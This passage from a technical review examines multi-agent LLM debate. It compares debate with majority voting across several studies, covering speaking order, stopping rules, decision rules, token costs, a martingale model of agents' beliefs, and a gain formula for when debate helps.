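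Even when all agents answer at once, each has to read the others' answers in some order. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied only this order in debates with ten agents and one exchange. Putting the agents with correct answers last raised accuracy on a logic test from 41.2% to 64.0% with a small Qwen model, and from 87.2% to 90.4% with GPT-4o-mini. In a separate test with up to 80 agents, later answers had more influence whether they were right or wrong.

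Nobody can use that order in practice, since it requires knowing the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried putting the agent with the most common answer last. The Qwen model's score rose to 50.0% and GPT-4o-mini's to 89.2%. But this gives extra weight to an answer that is already popular, which hurts when that answer is wrong. Shuffling the order was no more accurate on average than keeping it fixed, but it does keep one agent from being last on every question.

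Agents usually read each other's full answers so that they can check the reasoning. In the chest of gems example, the agent with the wrong answer could correct its number of rubies because it saw how the other had calculated it. If it had seen only "595", it could have accepted or rejected that answer, but it could not have checked the calculation. When answers are long, a summary that keeps the main steps is a reasonable compromise. According to Motger and colleagues, summaries can cut the cost substantially with competitive results, at the risk of losing an important detail.

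In CIPHER, one approach in the survey, agents exchange lists of numbers instead of words. The numbers represent several possible words at once, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. CIPHER scored 0.5 to 5 percent better than debate in ordinary language, with the largest gains for small models. But people can't read the exchange, so they can't see where an argument went wrong.

### When to stop

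Most of the benefit of a debate seems to come early. Du and colleagues found that answers improved over the first four rounds, counting the independent answers as the first, and little after that. When Kaesberg and colleagues made agents talk for one to ten rounds before voting, accuracy tended to fall slightly as the rounds increased, apart from an unexplained jump at the tenth. When Liang and colleagues fixed the length in advance, they got their best translations after one round, and forcing the debate to continue made the translations worse.

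Fixing the number of rounds is simple and makes compute use predictable, but easy questions then use as much compute as hard ones. Liang and colleagues let a judge end the debate once it judged the question settled, and this worked better than every fixed number of rounds they tried. Most debates ended after one round, though harder sentences took longer.

A debate can instead stop as soon as all the agents agree, which needs no judge and takes less compute. With strong models, this rule may end most debates before they begin. For example, DyLAN's GPT-5 agents usually agreed at once. The system then gets the same result as an ordinary vote with no extra compute, which is sensible if the agents are usually right when they agree. However, the rule can't correct a mistake that every agent makes at the start, because the agents never debate that question.

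A final check after the decision doesn't seem to add much either. Kaesberg and colleagues showed agents the chosen answer and let them challenge it. The agents challenged 75% of the wrong answers that the researchers had planted. But when the agents replaced the debate's own answers, accuracy did not improve, and on the two reasoning tests about 3% of the answers got worse.

### Seven ways to decide

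Of the 97 surveyed designs with an explicit decision method, 46.4% use a majority vote and 20.6% require consensus. Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven decision rules, keeping the model, the prompts and the three automatically generated personas the same.

Three of the rules use consensus. The agents work on one shared solution until enough of them accept it, which means more than half, more than 66%, or all. The other four put several solutions to a vote:

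- In simple voting, each agent has one vote.
- In ranked voting, each agent orders the solutions from best to worst.
- In cumulative voting, each agent divides up to 25 points among them.
- In approval voting, each agent votes for as many as it likes.

Approval voting failed to reach a decision 59% of the time, because the agents tended to approve everything. The table omits approval voting and averages the other rules. All the results come from Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024. The first column shows the results for one agent reasoning step by step.

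| Test | One agent | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (specialist science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multistep questions) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (long murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. On average, consensus led by 2.8 points on the three knowledge tests, and voting led by 13.2 points on the three reasoning tests. They argue that voting lets agents pursue several lines of reasoning until the end, while consensus makes more than one agent check each fact.

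The pattern is less regular than the averages make it look. Two-thirds of voting's lead on reasoning comes from the murder mysteries, and voting and consensus do equally well on StrategyQA. On SQuAD, where some questions have no answer in the text, voting did better on questions with an answer and consensus did better on those without one. So voting's advantage may depend less on whether a task involves reasoning than on whether it rewards committing to an answer.

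The knowledge result is also shaky. With three agents, "more than half" and "more than 66%" should both require two agents to agree, so the two rules should score about the same. They differed by 1.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the test. Consensus led by 2.3 points on MMLU and 1.3 on GPQA, both within that range, and only its 4.9-point lead on MMLU-Pro was larger.

The rules also changed the length of the debate. Agents had to talk for three rounds before they could vote, while consensus could end the discussion at once. Debates averaged 3.38 rounds with voting and 1.42 with consensus. The comparison is therefore between a longer debate that ends in a vote and a shorter one that ends in agreement, and consensus uses less compute.

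A judge can also decide when the agents still disagree. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment by Xiong and colleagues in which a judge did better than a majority vote after a fixed number of rounds without agreement. Unlike a vote, a judge can side with one agent against two if that agent's argument is better, but a biased judge can spoil every decision. Only 4.0% of the designs in the survey combine the two methods, usually by calling a judge when the agents are tied or can't agree.

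The best way to end a debate usually depends on the form of the answer. A vote is enough for a yes-or-no question such as "Do the accounts hide a loss?", but "What do the accounts hide, and how?" needs an agent to read the debate and write a reply. A team that is unsure can test the options on its own questions. *MALLM* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) provides an open framework in which users can change the personas, discussion format and decision rule separately.

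### What a small debate costs

Suppose three agents each write an answer to a question and then revise it in two rounds of debate, and each answer is 500 tokens long. The debate generates nine answers, or 4,500 tokens. A fair comparison is a majority vote over nine samples, which uses the same number of tokens. A vote over the three first answers would use only a third as many.

The debate also has to read more. In round 0, each agent reads only the question, which comes to 600 tokens for all three. In each later round, an agent reads the question and all three previous answers, including its own:

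200 + 3 × 500 = 1,700 tokens.

Three agents doing this twice read 10,200 tokens, which brings the total to 10,800. The nine independent samples take 1,800. Du and colleagues' code would use at least 15,300 tokens with the same three agents and two debate rounds, because each agent rereads its whole history every time.

Reading a token usually costs less than generating one, but it still adds to the total. If it costs a fifth as much, the debate costs as much as about twelve independent answers. The debate is also slower, because the agents can't start a round until they have the answers from the last one, while all the samples for a vote can be generated at the same time.

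In general, *n* agents that debate for *d* rounds, with a question of *q* tokens and answers of *a* tokens, generate *n*(*d* + 1)*a* tokens and read

*n*(*d* + 1)*q* + *dn*²*a*.

The number of tokens read grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, so large debates use a lot of tokens. Going from three agents to six doubles the generated text to 9,000 tokens but raises the tokens read from 10,800 to 39,600. If the six agents are arranged in a ring and each reads only its own answer and those of its two neighbours, the tokens read fall to 21,600.

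Stopping early also changes the comparison. If the three agents agree in round 0 on 60% of questions and stop there, and use both debate rounds on the rest, the average falls from 4,500 generated tokens per question to 2,700. The fair comparison is then with a vote over five or six samples.

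## Whether debate beats a simple majority vote

A majority vote over the debaters' first answers often beats a single agent that answers once, so a debate can beat that agent even if the discussion contributes nothing. To measure what the discussion adds, researchers compare the debate with a vote over those first answers (round 0) or, more strictly, with a vote given the same token budget as the debate.

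*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad challenge to multi-agent debate (MAD). In its tests, which were mostly on medical questions, debate did not reliably beat a vote or other ways of prompting one model. Debate was also unusually sensitive to its settings, and some designs did much better after tuning.

### Five debate methods on nine tests

*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) extended the challenge to nine benchmarks, four models and five debate methods:

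- the standard procedure of Du and colleagues
- the debate between two sides and a judge that Liang and colleagues designed, here called Multi-Persona
- ChatEval, in which agents play roles such as critic and scientist
- Exchange-of-Thought, which attaches a confidence level to each answer
- AgentVerse, in which one agent recruits a solver and several expert critics for each question

The debates often failed to beat even one agent reasoning step by step. A companion post, ICLR Blogposts' *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, gives full scores for two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Counting every pairing of a debate method with a test and a model gives these totals:

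| Debate compared with | Debate higher | Equal | Debate lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer (nine tests) | 16 | 2 | 72 |
| Majority vote (seven tests) | 9 | 0 | 61 |

The second row leaves out two programming tests because correct programs are rarely identical, so a simple vote can't tally matching answers. The totals count any difference in score as a win or a loss, including some under one percentage point.

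Some of debate's losses to majority voting have little to do with debate. AgentVerse requires answers in a strict format, which Llama often failed to produce. Llama scored 5.5% on school maths with AgentVerse, while a single Llama agent scored 80.1%. Even when the results for Llama with AgentVerse are excluded, debate beat the vote in only 8 of 63 comparisons.

Some of the wins are doubtful too. Six of the nine came with Llama, all on tests where the vote scored lower than a single step-by-step answer. On competition maths, the vote got 30.0% and the single answer 40.1%. Voting rarely lowers accuracy that much, so the program may have collected or scored the votes incorrectly. The other three wins, with GPT-4o-mini, were all by less than two points.

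Multi-Persona was usually the worst of the five. With GPT-4o-mini it scored 51.9% on competition maths, while the majority vote scored 74.0%. Most of these questions lack the traps that helped its negative debater in the tests by Liang and colleagues.

The post also compares each method's answers with those of a single agent. Voting corrected many wrong answers and changed few right ones to wrong. Multi-Persona and AgentVerse sometimes corrected about as many, but they also changed more right answers to wrong. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably help.

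These benchmarks may be poorly suited to showing the benefits of debate. ICLR Blogposts points out that most of the questions depend on a single piece of knowledge. An agent either has it or doesn't, so several agents have little to work out together.

### Five agents on seven tests

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of voting from the effect of discussion more directly. Five copies of one model answered each question, and the baseline was a vote over those answers. In the debates, five agents then read one another's answers and revised their own for two, three or five rounds before voting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after two rounds for two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

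| Test | Qwen, one agent | Qwen, vote | Qwen, debate | Llama, one agent | Llama, vote | Llama, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 73.2 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| School maths | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 37.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Sentence completion | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
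| Common sense | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 67.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| Choosing the better reply | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 44.4 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Average | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

The majority vote had a higher average than the debate with both models, even though it used five answers per question and the debate used fifteen.

The vote was much better than debate at mathematics, which accounts for much of its average lead, but the two were about equal on the other tests. With Qwen, debate beat the vote on four of the seven tests and tied on a fifth. Without arithmetic and school maths, debate would lead by 1.3 points with Qwen and trail by 1.4 with Llama.

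Voting works particularly well for arithmetic because agents that slip at different steps get different wrong numbers, so the right number can win with only two votes out of five. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough independent agents, the vote almost always finds the right answer if each agent is more likely to give it than any other single answer. For example, each agent could have a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 20% chance of giving each of three wrong ones. For yes-or-no questions, the condition is that each agent is right more than half the time.

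Debate's wins were small. Its largest lead with Qwen was on common sense, where it got eight more questions right out of 300. In formal logic, it led by two questions out of 126, but another table in the paper gives a lower score for the same debate, which would put it two questions behind. In the last test, agents had to choose which of two replies human raters had preferred, and neither method usefully improved on the 50% expected from guessing.

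Longer debates were usually less accurate. Qwen's average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five, and Llama's fell from 69.3% to 67.9% and then 67.6%. Debates in a sparse network showed the same decline. There were exceptions, such as Llama's accuracy on arithmetic, which rose from 82% to 85% but stayed below the 89% from majority vote.

A third design, in which a central agent combined the others' answers after each round, did even worse. It averaged 65.5% with Qwen after two rounds, lower than one agent alone.

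The gap was smaller with larger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote and a two-round debate scored within half a point of each other on school maths and sentence completion. With three GPT-4 agents and one debate round, the difference was about one point or less on all four tests. When the vote already scores above 90%, there is little room to improve on it. Results were mixed when the small Qwen agents were given different personas. Debate beat the vote on medicine, 84.2% to 82.4%, but lost on school maths, 80.3% to 93.7%.

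Choi and colleagues also tested debate on news summaries, where a vote isn't possible. They scored the best agent's summary by how many words it shared with a reference summary. The scores hardly changed over three rounds, but the test covered only 30 articles, and word overlap is a crude measure of quality.

### How reading the answers can decide the result

Part of the disagreement with earlier papers may come from the program that extracts the final answer from each agent's text. If an agent solves a problem correctly but writes the result in an unexpected form, the program may miss it and mark it wrong.

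Choi and colleagues told every agent to end with its answer in a fixed format inside curly brackets. They then compared their method of scoring school maths answers with the one Du and colleagues used, again with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Fixed answer format | Earlier scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 87.1% | 66.2% |
| Majority vote | 94.0% | 67.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 88.7% | 75.3% |

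Debate beats the vote by 8.3 points with the earlier method but loses by 5.3 with the fixed format. Some of debate's original advantage may therefore have come from agents stating their answers more clearly on a second try. Du and colleagues' results may still be right, because they used a different model, which may have followed their format better. Even so, anyone comparing debate with voting should read a sample of the answers scored as wrong before trusting a difference of a few points.

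### Why discussion may leave the average unchanged

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for these results. In their model, each agent has a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to that answer's count. For example, an agent with a count of 2 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one is right with probability 2/3. Each time an agent reads another agent's answer, it adds 1 to its count for that answer.

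Suppose this agent reads one answer from a peer with the same beliefs.

- With probability 2/3 the peer is right. The counts become (3, 1), and the agent's belief in the right answer rises to 3/4.
- With probability 1/3 the peer is wrong. The counts become (2, 2), and the belief falls to 1/2.

The expected belief after reading is

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3,

which is where it started. The peer is more likely to be right than wrong, but a wrong answer moves the agent further, and the two effects cancel exactly.

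The same thing happens with any counts and any number of peers. Let *a* be the agent's count for the right answer and *s* the sum of all its counts, so that its belief in the right answer is *p* = *a*/*s*. The agent reads *m* answers. If its peers have the same belief, each answer is right with probability *p*, and on average *mp* of them are right. The agent's expected new belief is

(*a* + *mp*) / (*s* + *m*) = (*sp* + *mp*) / (*s* + *m*) = *p*.

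The next round starts from the new counts, and the argument applies again. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, meaning that the best forecast of its next value is its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example, since playing longer doesn't raise the expected total. One debate may move every agent to the right answer and another may move them all to a wrong one, but further rounds don't change the average over many debates.

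The model also explains why early answers matter most. One more answer moves an agent with counts (2, 1) from 67% to 75% or 50%. An agent with counts (20, 10) also starts at 67% but moves only to 68% or 65%.

The theorem is about the average agent, so a majority vote can still get worse after debate. If five agents all start with counts of (2, 1), their majority is right 79.0% of the time before any discussion. Each agent then reads all five answers, including its own. If four answers were right, every agent moves to counts of (6, 2) and a 75% belief in the right answer; if two were right, every agent moves to (4, 4) and 50%. Averaged over all the possibilities, each agent is still right two-thirds of the time, but a new vote is right only 75.7% of the time.

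The vote loses accuracy because the agents no longer make independent errors. They have all read the same five answers, so an unlucky first round misleads all of them. Correlated errors also limited the benefit of voting among similar models, but here the discussion creates the correlation. This could be one reason why longer debates did worse in the experiments.

### What the theorem assumes

In the model, agents count answers and ignore arguments, so a careful proof and a lucky guess both add 1. In the example of the gems in the chest, one agent corrected its number of rubies after reading the other's calculation, which the theorem doesn't account for. The average will rise if right answers come with more convincing reasons than wrong ones, because they will change more minds, and it will fall if wrong answers sound better. The theorem therefore shows that debate needs something more than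 an exchange of opinions, such as reasons that the agents can check, but it doesn't prove that debate is useless.

The model also assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. This holds when identical agents all read one another. It can fail in a ring, where an agent may sit between two better-informed neighbours. In expectation, some agents can then improve and others can get worse, but the group's average stays the same if the ring is symmetrical and every agent has the same total count.

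Choi and colleagues checked the prediction against their experiments. In one test on formal logic, they ran the next debate round five times from the same starting point and compared the agents' average accuracy before and after. The average changed by at most 2.3 points in any of three rounds, with either model. The agents in that test formed a sparse network, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to sparse networks.

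Over five rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others' responses, the Qwen agents' average accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of its starting level on four of the seven tests. But in formal logic it fell from 49.4% in round 1 to 40.5% in round 5, a larger drop than chance would usually produce if debate had no average effect on accuracy.

A bigger problem may arise before those measurements start. Qwen agents averaged 54.0% on the arithmetic questions in round 1, while a Qwen agent answering alone got 81.4%. On school maths, the figures were 77.4% and 87.1%. If round 1 means the answers after the first exchange, that exchange greatly reduced accuracy, which the theorem doesn't predict. If it means the independent answers, the two sets of figures should nearly match, so something in the prompts or the scoring must have differed. In both cases, the flat accuracy after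 round 1 supports the theorem less than it seems to.

Choi and colleagues also tried changing the rules in favour of correct answers. When a program with access to the right answer stopped agents from abandoning it, the score in formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%, so agents had been reaching correct answers and then losing them. No real system can use that rule, so the researchers tried having agents keep an answer that matched the previous majority, or adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. These changes made the debate more like a vote, and Qwen's two-round average rose from about 73% to about 76%, close to the plain vote's 76.9%. Other ways of escaping the theorem's assumptions, such as mixing different models, need separate tests.

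### Revising alone

Debaters can both reconsider their own answers and read those of others. A vote over first answers allows neither, so comparing it with debate can't show which of the two matters. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) adds a useful control in which agents also revise their work over three rounds, but each sees only its own.

On GSM-Hard, a set of school maths problems with awkwardly large numbers, Qwen2.5-7B got 25.6% right when it answered once. Agents that debated reached 58.8%, and agents that revised their answers alone reached 61.0%. Comparing debate only with the single answer would therefore overstate its benefit, since the agents did slightly better without debating.

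Another small model, Ministral-3-8B, did much worse. It got 24.7% of problems right with one answer, 48.3% after revising alone, and only 20.7% after a debate. Debate used 23,816 tokens per problem, compared with 10,707 for revising alone. On a set of hard general-knowledge questions, revising alone matched or beat debate for all three models tested.

These results also show a limit of the counting model. In that model, an agent that rereads only its own answer doesn't improve on average either, but here it more than doubled its score. Combining several agents' answers at the end may explain some of the gain, but agents probably also found mistakes when they worked through the problem again. The discussion didn't help even though the agents were apparently doing more than counting opinions.

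### Settling prediction markets

Most of these tests use short questions with one fixed answer, often ones that models may have seen in training. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested agents on a practical task that requires interpreting incomplete evidence. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The agents had to decide whether the event had happened under the contract's rules.

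The test used 1,189 yes-or-no questions from the American exchange Kalshi, on subjects such as politics, sport and entertainment. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a GPT model that the paper calls GPT-5 nano in some places and GPT-4o in others. For each question, all three received the same web sources, up to ten in total. In the simple vote, they answered independently. In the debate, they answered, read one another's reasoning once, and then voted.

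| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek) | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Debate, one round | 76.1% |

Voting helped little because the models made many of the same mistakes. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. If the three models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have scored about 91%.

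The debate's result looks like strong evidence that discussion does harm. Kota attributes the result to confident but mistaken agents who talked others out of correct answers, but other figures in the paper don't support that explanation.

The three agents gave 3,567 answers in the final round of the debates, and only 88 differed from the same agent's first answer. Of those changes, 45 went from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Debate got about 81 fewer questions right than the vote did. Even if every harmful change had made the group's answer wrong and no helpful change had corrected one, that would explain only 45 questions of that gap.

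Most of the gap must therefore have existed before the agents read anything from one another. When all three models gave the same first answer, they were right 88.3% of the time in the voting run but only 80.2% of the time in round 0 of the debate run. Kota describes the two procedures as identical up to that point, so something else must have differed, perhaps the prompts or the models' settings.

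A better comparison would use votes from round 0 of the debate run itself, so that both methods start from the same answers. The nearly equal numbers of good and bad changes suggest that the two methods would have nearly tied. This roughly matches the counting model's prediction, even though these agents were different models and could read one another's reasons. A near tie would also mean that the second set of model calls added little accuracy.

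Even before any debate, agreement among the independent answers was a useful sign of accuracy. The majority was right 88.3% of the time when the agents were unanimous, but only 57.8% of the time when they split two to one. If the system answered only when all three agreed with high confidence, it would handle 47% of the questions with 97.9% accuracy and could leave the rest to people. Debate did not help much with the harder questions. On the 58 questions where the agents first disagreed and then reached agreement, they were right 56.9% of the time.

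### Feedback on research papers

Some tasks, such as commenting on a researcher's draft, have no answer to vote on, since three reviews can't be reduced to the most common one. Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, tested whether debate helps with this kind of work. They published their plan before running the experiment, which prevented them from choosing a favourable analysis afterwards.

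One study compared three AI reports on each of 44 meta-analyses in economics, which are papers that combine the results of many earlier studies. A leading model wrote one report in a single pass, and two multi-agent debate tools, mad-research and paper-workshop, wrote the others. All the reports followed the same template and had similar lengths. The researchers who wrote the meta-analyses ranked the three reports on their own paper by how useful they would be for improving it, without knowing which system had written which.

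Havranek and Irsova had built both debate tools and expected them to win, but the authors preferred the single pass. On average, they ranked it 0.66 places above mad-research (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). The ranking had only three places, so the largest possible gap was two. Paper-workshop used about thirty times as many tokens as the single pass.

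A vote over round 0 can isolate the effect of discussion, but this experiment can't, because the tools differed from the single pass in more than the exchange between agents. Another debate tool might do better, and the authors were judging finished papers, so nobody measured whether the advice improved a draft. But debate had a much larger token budget, and the authors knew the papers better than anyone. For this task, there is no sign that the extra computation was worthwhile.

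The choice of judge could have reversed the conclusion. Havranek and Irsova also had AI models rank the reports. Gemini, whose model family had written none of them, put paper-workshop first, so a study that relied on Gemini's judgment would have reported a win for debate. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the journal's real referee report last, while authors who remembered that report usually ranked it first.

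## Conditions under which debate adds accuracy

A majority vote usually matches or beats a debate on average, but debate helps on some questions and hurts on others. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a formula in *When Debate Helps* that separates the two kinds of questions.

### The gain formula

The formula starts from the independent answers in round 0 and sorts the questions into three groups. In the first, the majority vote is right. In the second, the vote is wrong but at least one agent has the right answer, and the share of questions in this group is the recoverable headroom. In the third, no agent has the right answer. Three rates then describe what the debate does:

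- The recovery rate is the share of outvoted right answers that the debate rescues.
- The discovery rate is the share of questions in the third group that the debate ends up getting right.
- The damage rate is the share of the vote's right answers that the debate turns into wrong ones.

The gain over the vote is

headroom × recovery rate + share with no right answer × discovery rate − share the vote had right × damage rate.

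Suppose the vote is right on 70 questions out of 100, the right answer is present but outvoted on 12, and it is absent on 18. If the debate recovers 40% of the 12, discovers 5% of the 18 and spoils 6% of the 70, the gain is

0.40 × 12 + 0.05 × 18 − 0.06 × 70 = 4.8 + 0.9 − 4.2 = 1.5 questions.

If the damage rate rises from 6% to 8%, the gain shrinks to 0.1, and a slightly higher rate puts the vote ahead. Each extra percentage point of damage loses 0.7 of a question, while each extra point of recovery adds only 0.12. A designer who can improve only one rate by a point therefore gains more by reducing damage.

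The same debate would do worse on an easier test. If the vote were right on 90 of 100 questions, and the correct answer were outvoted on 4 and absent from the agents' answers on 6, debate with the same three rates would lower the score by 3.5 questions.

The formula is true by definition, so it can't predict a gain until someone has measured the rates. A team can measure the rates on any set of questions with known answers if it keeps its agents' round 0 answers.

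### Measurements on two models

Zhao and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, on eight sets of questions: two of competition maths, one of graduate science (GPQA) and five subjects from a general-knowledge test. Four agents wrote 16 answers over the course of a debate, and a majority vote after the third exchange decided the result. This was compared with a vote over 20 answers from the same model. The two methods therefore used roughly the same number of answers, though the debaters also had to read each other's work.

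| Method | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 20 answers | 71.6% | 58.2% |
| Plain debate | 74.8% | 60.1% |
| Debate among complementary agents, chosen without an answer key | 76.2% | 61.5% |
| Debate among complementary agents, chosen with an answer key | 77.0% | 62.6% |

Most of plain debate's 3.2-point lead over the vote with Qwen comes from one set of moral questions, where debate got 30 of 60 right and the vote got 18. Its lead on the other seven sets averages 0.8 points. Scores on the moral questions were also unstable. A vote over slightly altered copies of Qwen got 70% right, compared with 30% for the unaltered model. Plain debate averaged 68% when Zhao and colleagues reran it five times, up from 50% in the original run, although they report the same sampling settings for both. They didn't rerun the vote, so the size of debate's lead over it is uncertain.

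The complementary agents are variants of one model, made by adding small random changes to its weights. The variants with the highest scores on practice questions may all solve the same ones, so Zhao and colleagues added agents one at a time, each time taking the one that solved the most practice questions the team had missed. Suppose variant A solves questions 1 to 8 out of 10, B solves 1 to 7, and C solves only 7 to 10. Adding C to A covers all ten questions, while adding B covers only eight, even though B has a higher score than C. Their version without an answer key uses agreement among the variants as a substitute for correctness.

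One team chosen this way for competition maths included a variant that ranked 181st out of 500 on its own. The team chosen with the answer key had at least one member who was right on 283 of 300 new maths questions, compared with 278 for the four top scorers. Across the five reruns, debates among complementary agents beat plain debates by an average of 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the model and selection method. Two of these four gains were barely distinguishable from zero.

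Zhao and colleagues also used competition maths to choose teams, then tested them on 300 general-knowledge questions. The table converts their percentages into numbers of questions.

| Team | Vote right | Outvoted | Recovered | Discovered | Spoiled | Debate right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no answer key | 217 | 35 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 229 |
| Qwen, answer key | 226 | 25 | 12 | 1 | 9 | 230 |
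| OLMo, no answer key | 166 | 44 | 16 | 2 | 9 | 175 |
| OLMo, answer key | 162 | 46 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 169 |

All four debates improved accuracy because they corrected more answers than they spoiled. They almost never produced a correct answer that no agent had at the start, so their results depended on the agents' initial answers. Debate gained 12 questions for one Qwen team and 4 for the other, but the teams finished one question apart because the second began with a better vote. A large gain over the vote can therefore mean only that the vote was poor.

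Headroom also varied by subject. In plain debates with Qwen, the graduate science questions had 20.5 points of headroom and debate added 4.6 points. One of the maths sets had 2 points of headroom and debate added nothing. Across 20 combinations of team and test, the correlation between headroom and gain was 0.77. Part of that correlation is automatic, because both are measured from the same first vote and an unluckily low score on that vote raises both.

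All four OLMo teams had between 3.3 and 6.3 points of headroom on the same maths set, yet all four scored lower after debate than on their own first vote. The right answers were available, but the debates didn't settle on them often enough to make up for the correct first votes they overturned.

### Discussion or a better final choice

The debates ended in a majority vote, with a judge to break ties. A judge could raise the score without any discussion, so Zhao and colleagues applied the same final step to the answers from every round. Averaged over four Qwen teams and five tests, a plain vote in round 0, before any exchange, scored 76.1%, and adding the judge raised that to 76.5%. The score was 78.0% after one exchange and 78.5% after three, so the debate rounds accounted for about 2 of the 2.4 points gained.

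A larger vote would not have produced the same gain. On the four tests that allow the comparison, increasing the vote from 4 answers to 20 raised its average from 74.5% to 75.2%, while a plain debate with 16 answers reached 77.3%. The moral questions also contribute to that lead, though less.

Zhao and colleagues' control doesn't show that agents benefited from reading each other's answers, because in every exchange each agent also saw its own previous answer and was told to verify it. The study did not include a group that revised alone. In *The Cost of Consensus*, agents that revised alone did at least as well as debaters.

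The results suggest stopping debate after two or three exchanges, when accuracy levelled off and little disagreement was left to resolve. Between round 0 and round 5, the share of questions on which all four agents agreed rose from 66% to 96%. The accuracy lost because correct answers were outvoted fell from 7.9 points to 1.1, as some of those answers gained a majority and agents abandoned others.

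### Mixing different models

Different companies' models should offer more varied answers than copies of one model, although their errors overlap a good deal. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, an earlier version of *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. They slightly changed four existing debate methods so that each time an agent had to write something, either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B was chosen at random to write it. The table shows average accuracy over nine tests.

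| Debate method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard procedure | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report that mixing two models in a debate improved every method, by 2.7% to 8.2%, but they compare the mixed debate with the average of the two single-model debates. Compared with the better of the two, mixing raised the accuracy of the two simpler methods by about 2.4 points, made almost no difference to ChatEval and made AgentVerse worse.

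Mixing helped mainly on questions that only one of the two models could get right in its own debates, as the gain formula implies. But GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0% on the same nine tests when it answered once, step by step, without debate, which is slightly more than the best mixed debate. On the seven tests where a vote is possible, a majority vote over GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 80.4% and the best mixed debate 80.0%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a vote among mixed models, so some of the benefit they found may come from having both models' answers available, whether or not the models discuss them.

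*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with four of that year's leading models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The paper calls its design orchestration, but it works like a debate that ends in a vote, and no agent splits the task. Each agent can propose an answer or vote for one already proposed, and a new proposal restarts the voting. The agent whose answer wins then writes the final version, with access to all the other answers.

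| Test | Best single model | Four models together |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | Gemini, 85.9% | 87.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | GPT-5, 87.4% | 88.0% |
| MuSR (long stories such as murder mysteries) | Gemini, 69.6% | 68.3% |

Chance could easily produce differences this small. On the science test, the group led by three questions out of 198. The group's advantage is that nobody had to know in advance which model would be best, which changed from test to test. The comparison doesn't show what the discussion added, because Tian and colleagues did not report a vote over the four models' independent answers.

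At least one agent had the right answer on 95.5% of the science questions, but the group still got 16 of those questions wrong. In one of them, the agents had to work out how many of the listed stars a spectrograph could detect. Only Claude realized that the bright star Canopus would overload the detector, and it correctly answered two. The group chose Gemini's answer of three, citing Gemini's thorough reasoning.

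By contrast, debate helped on another question, about the distance to a quasar. Claude first calculated 6 gigaparsecs. After seeing that two other agents had results near 6 and 9, it checked the calculation again and arrived at 8, which was correct and won the vote. The disagreement helped by prompting Claude to recheck its work, although neither of the two answers it cited was right.

Agents followed each other more when they could see the votes already cast. The first answer to receive a vote then won 68% of the time, compared with 54% when votes were hidden. When agents could see which model had written each answer, more of them voted for their own, and ties rose from 14% to 23% of questions. These are good reasons to keep votes hidden and answers anonymous.

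### When an argument counts for more than a vote

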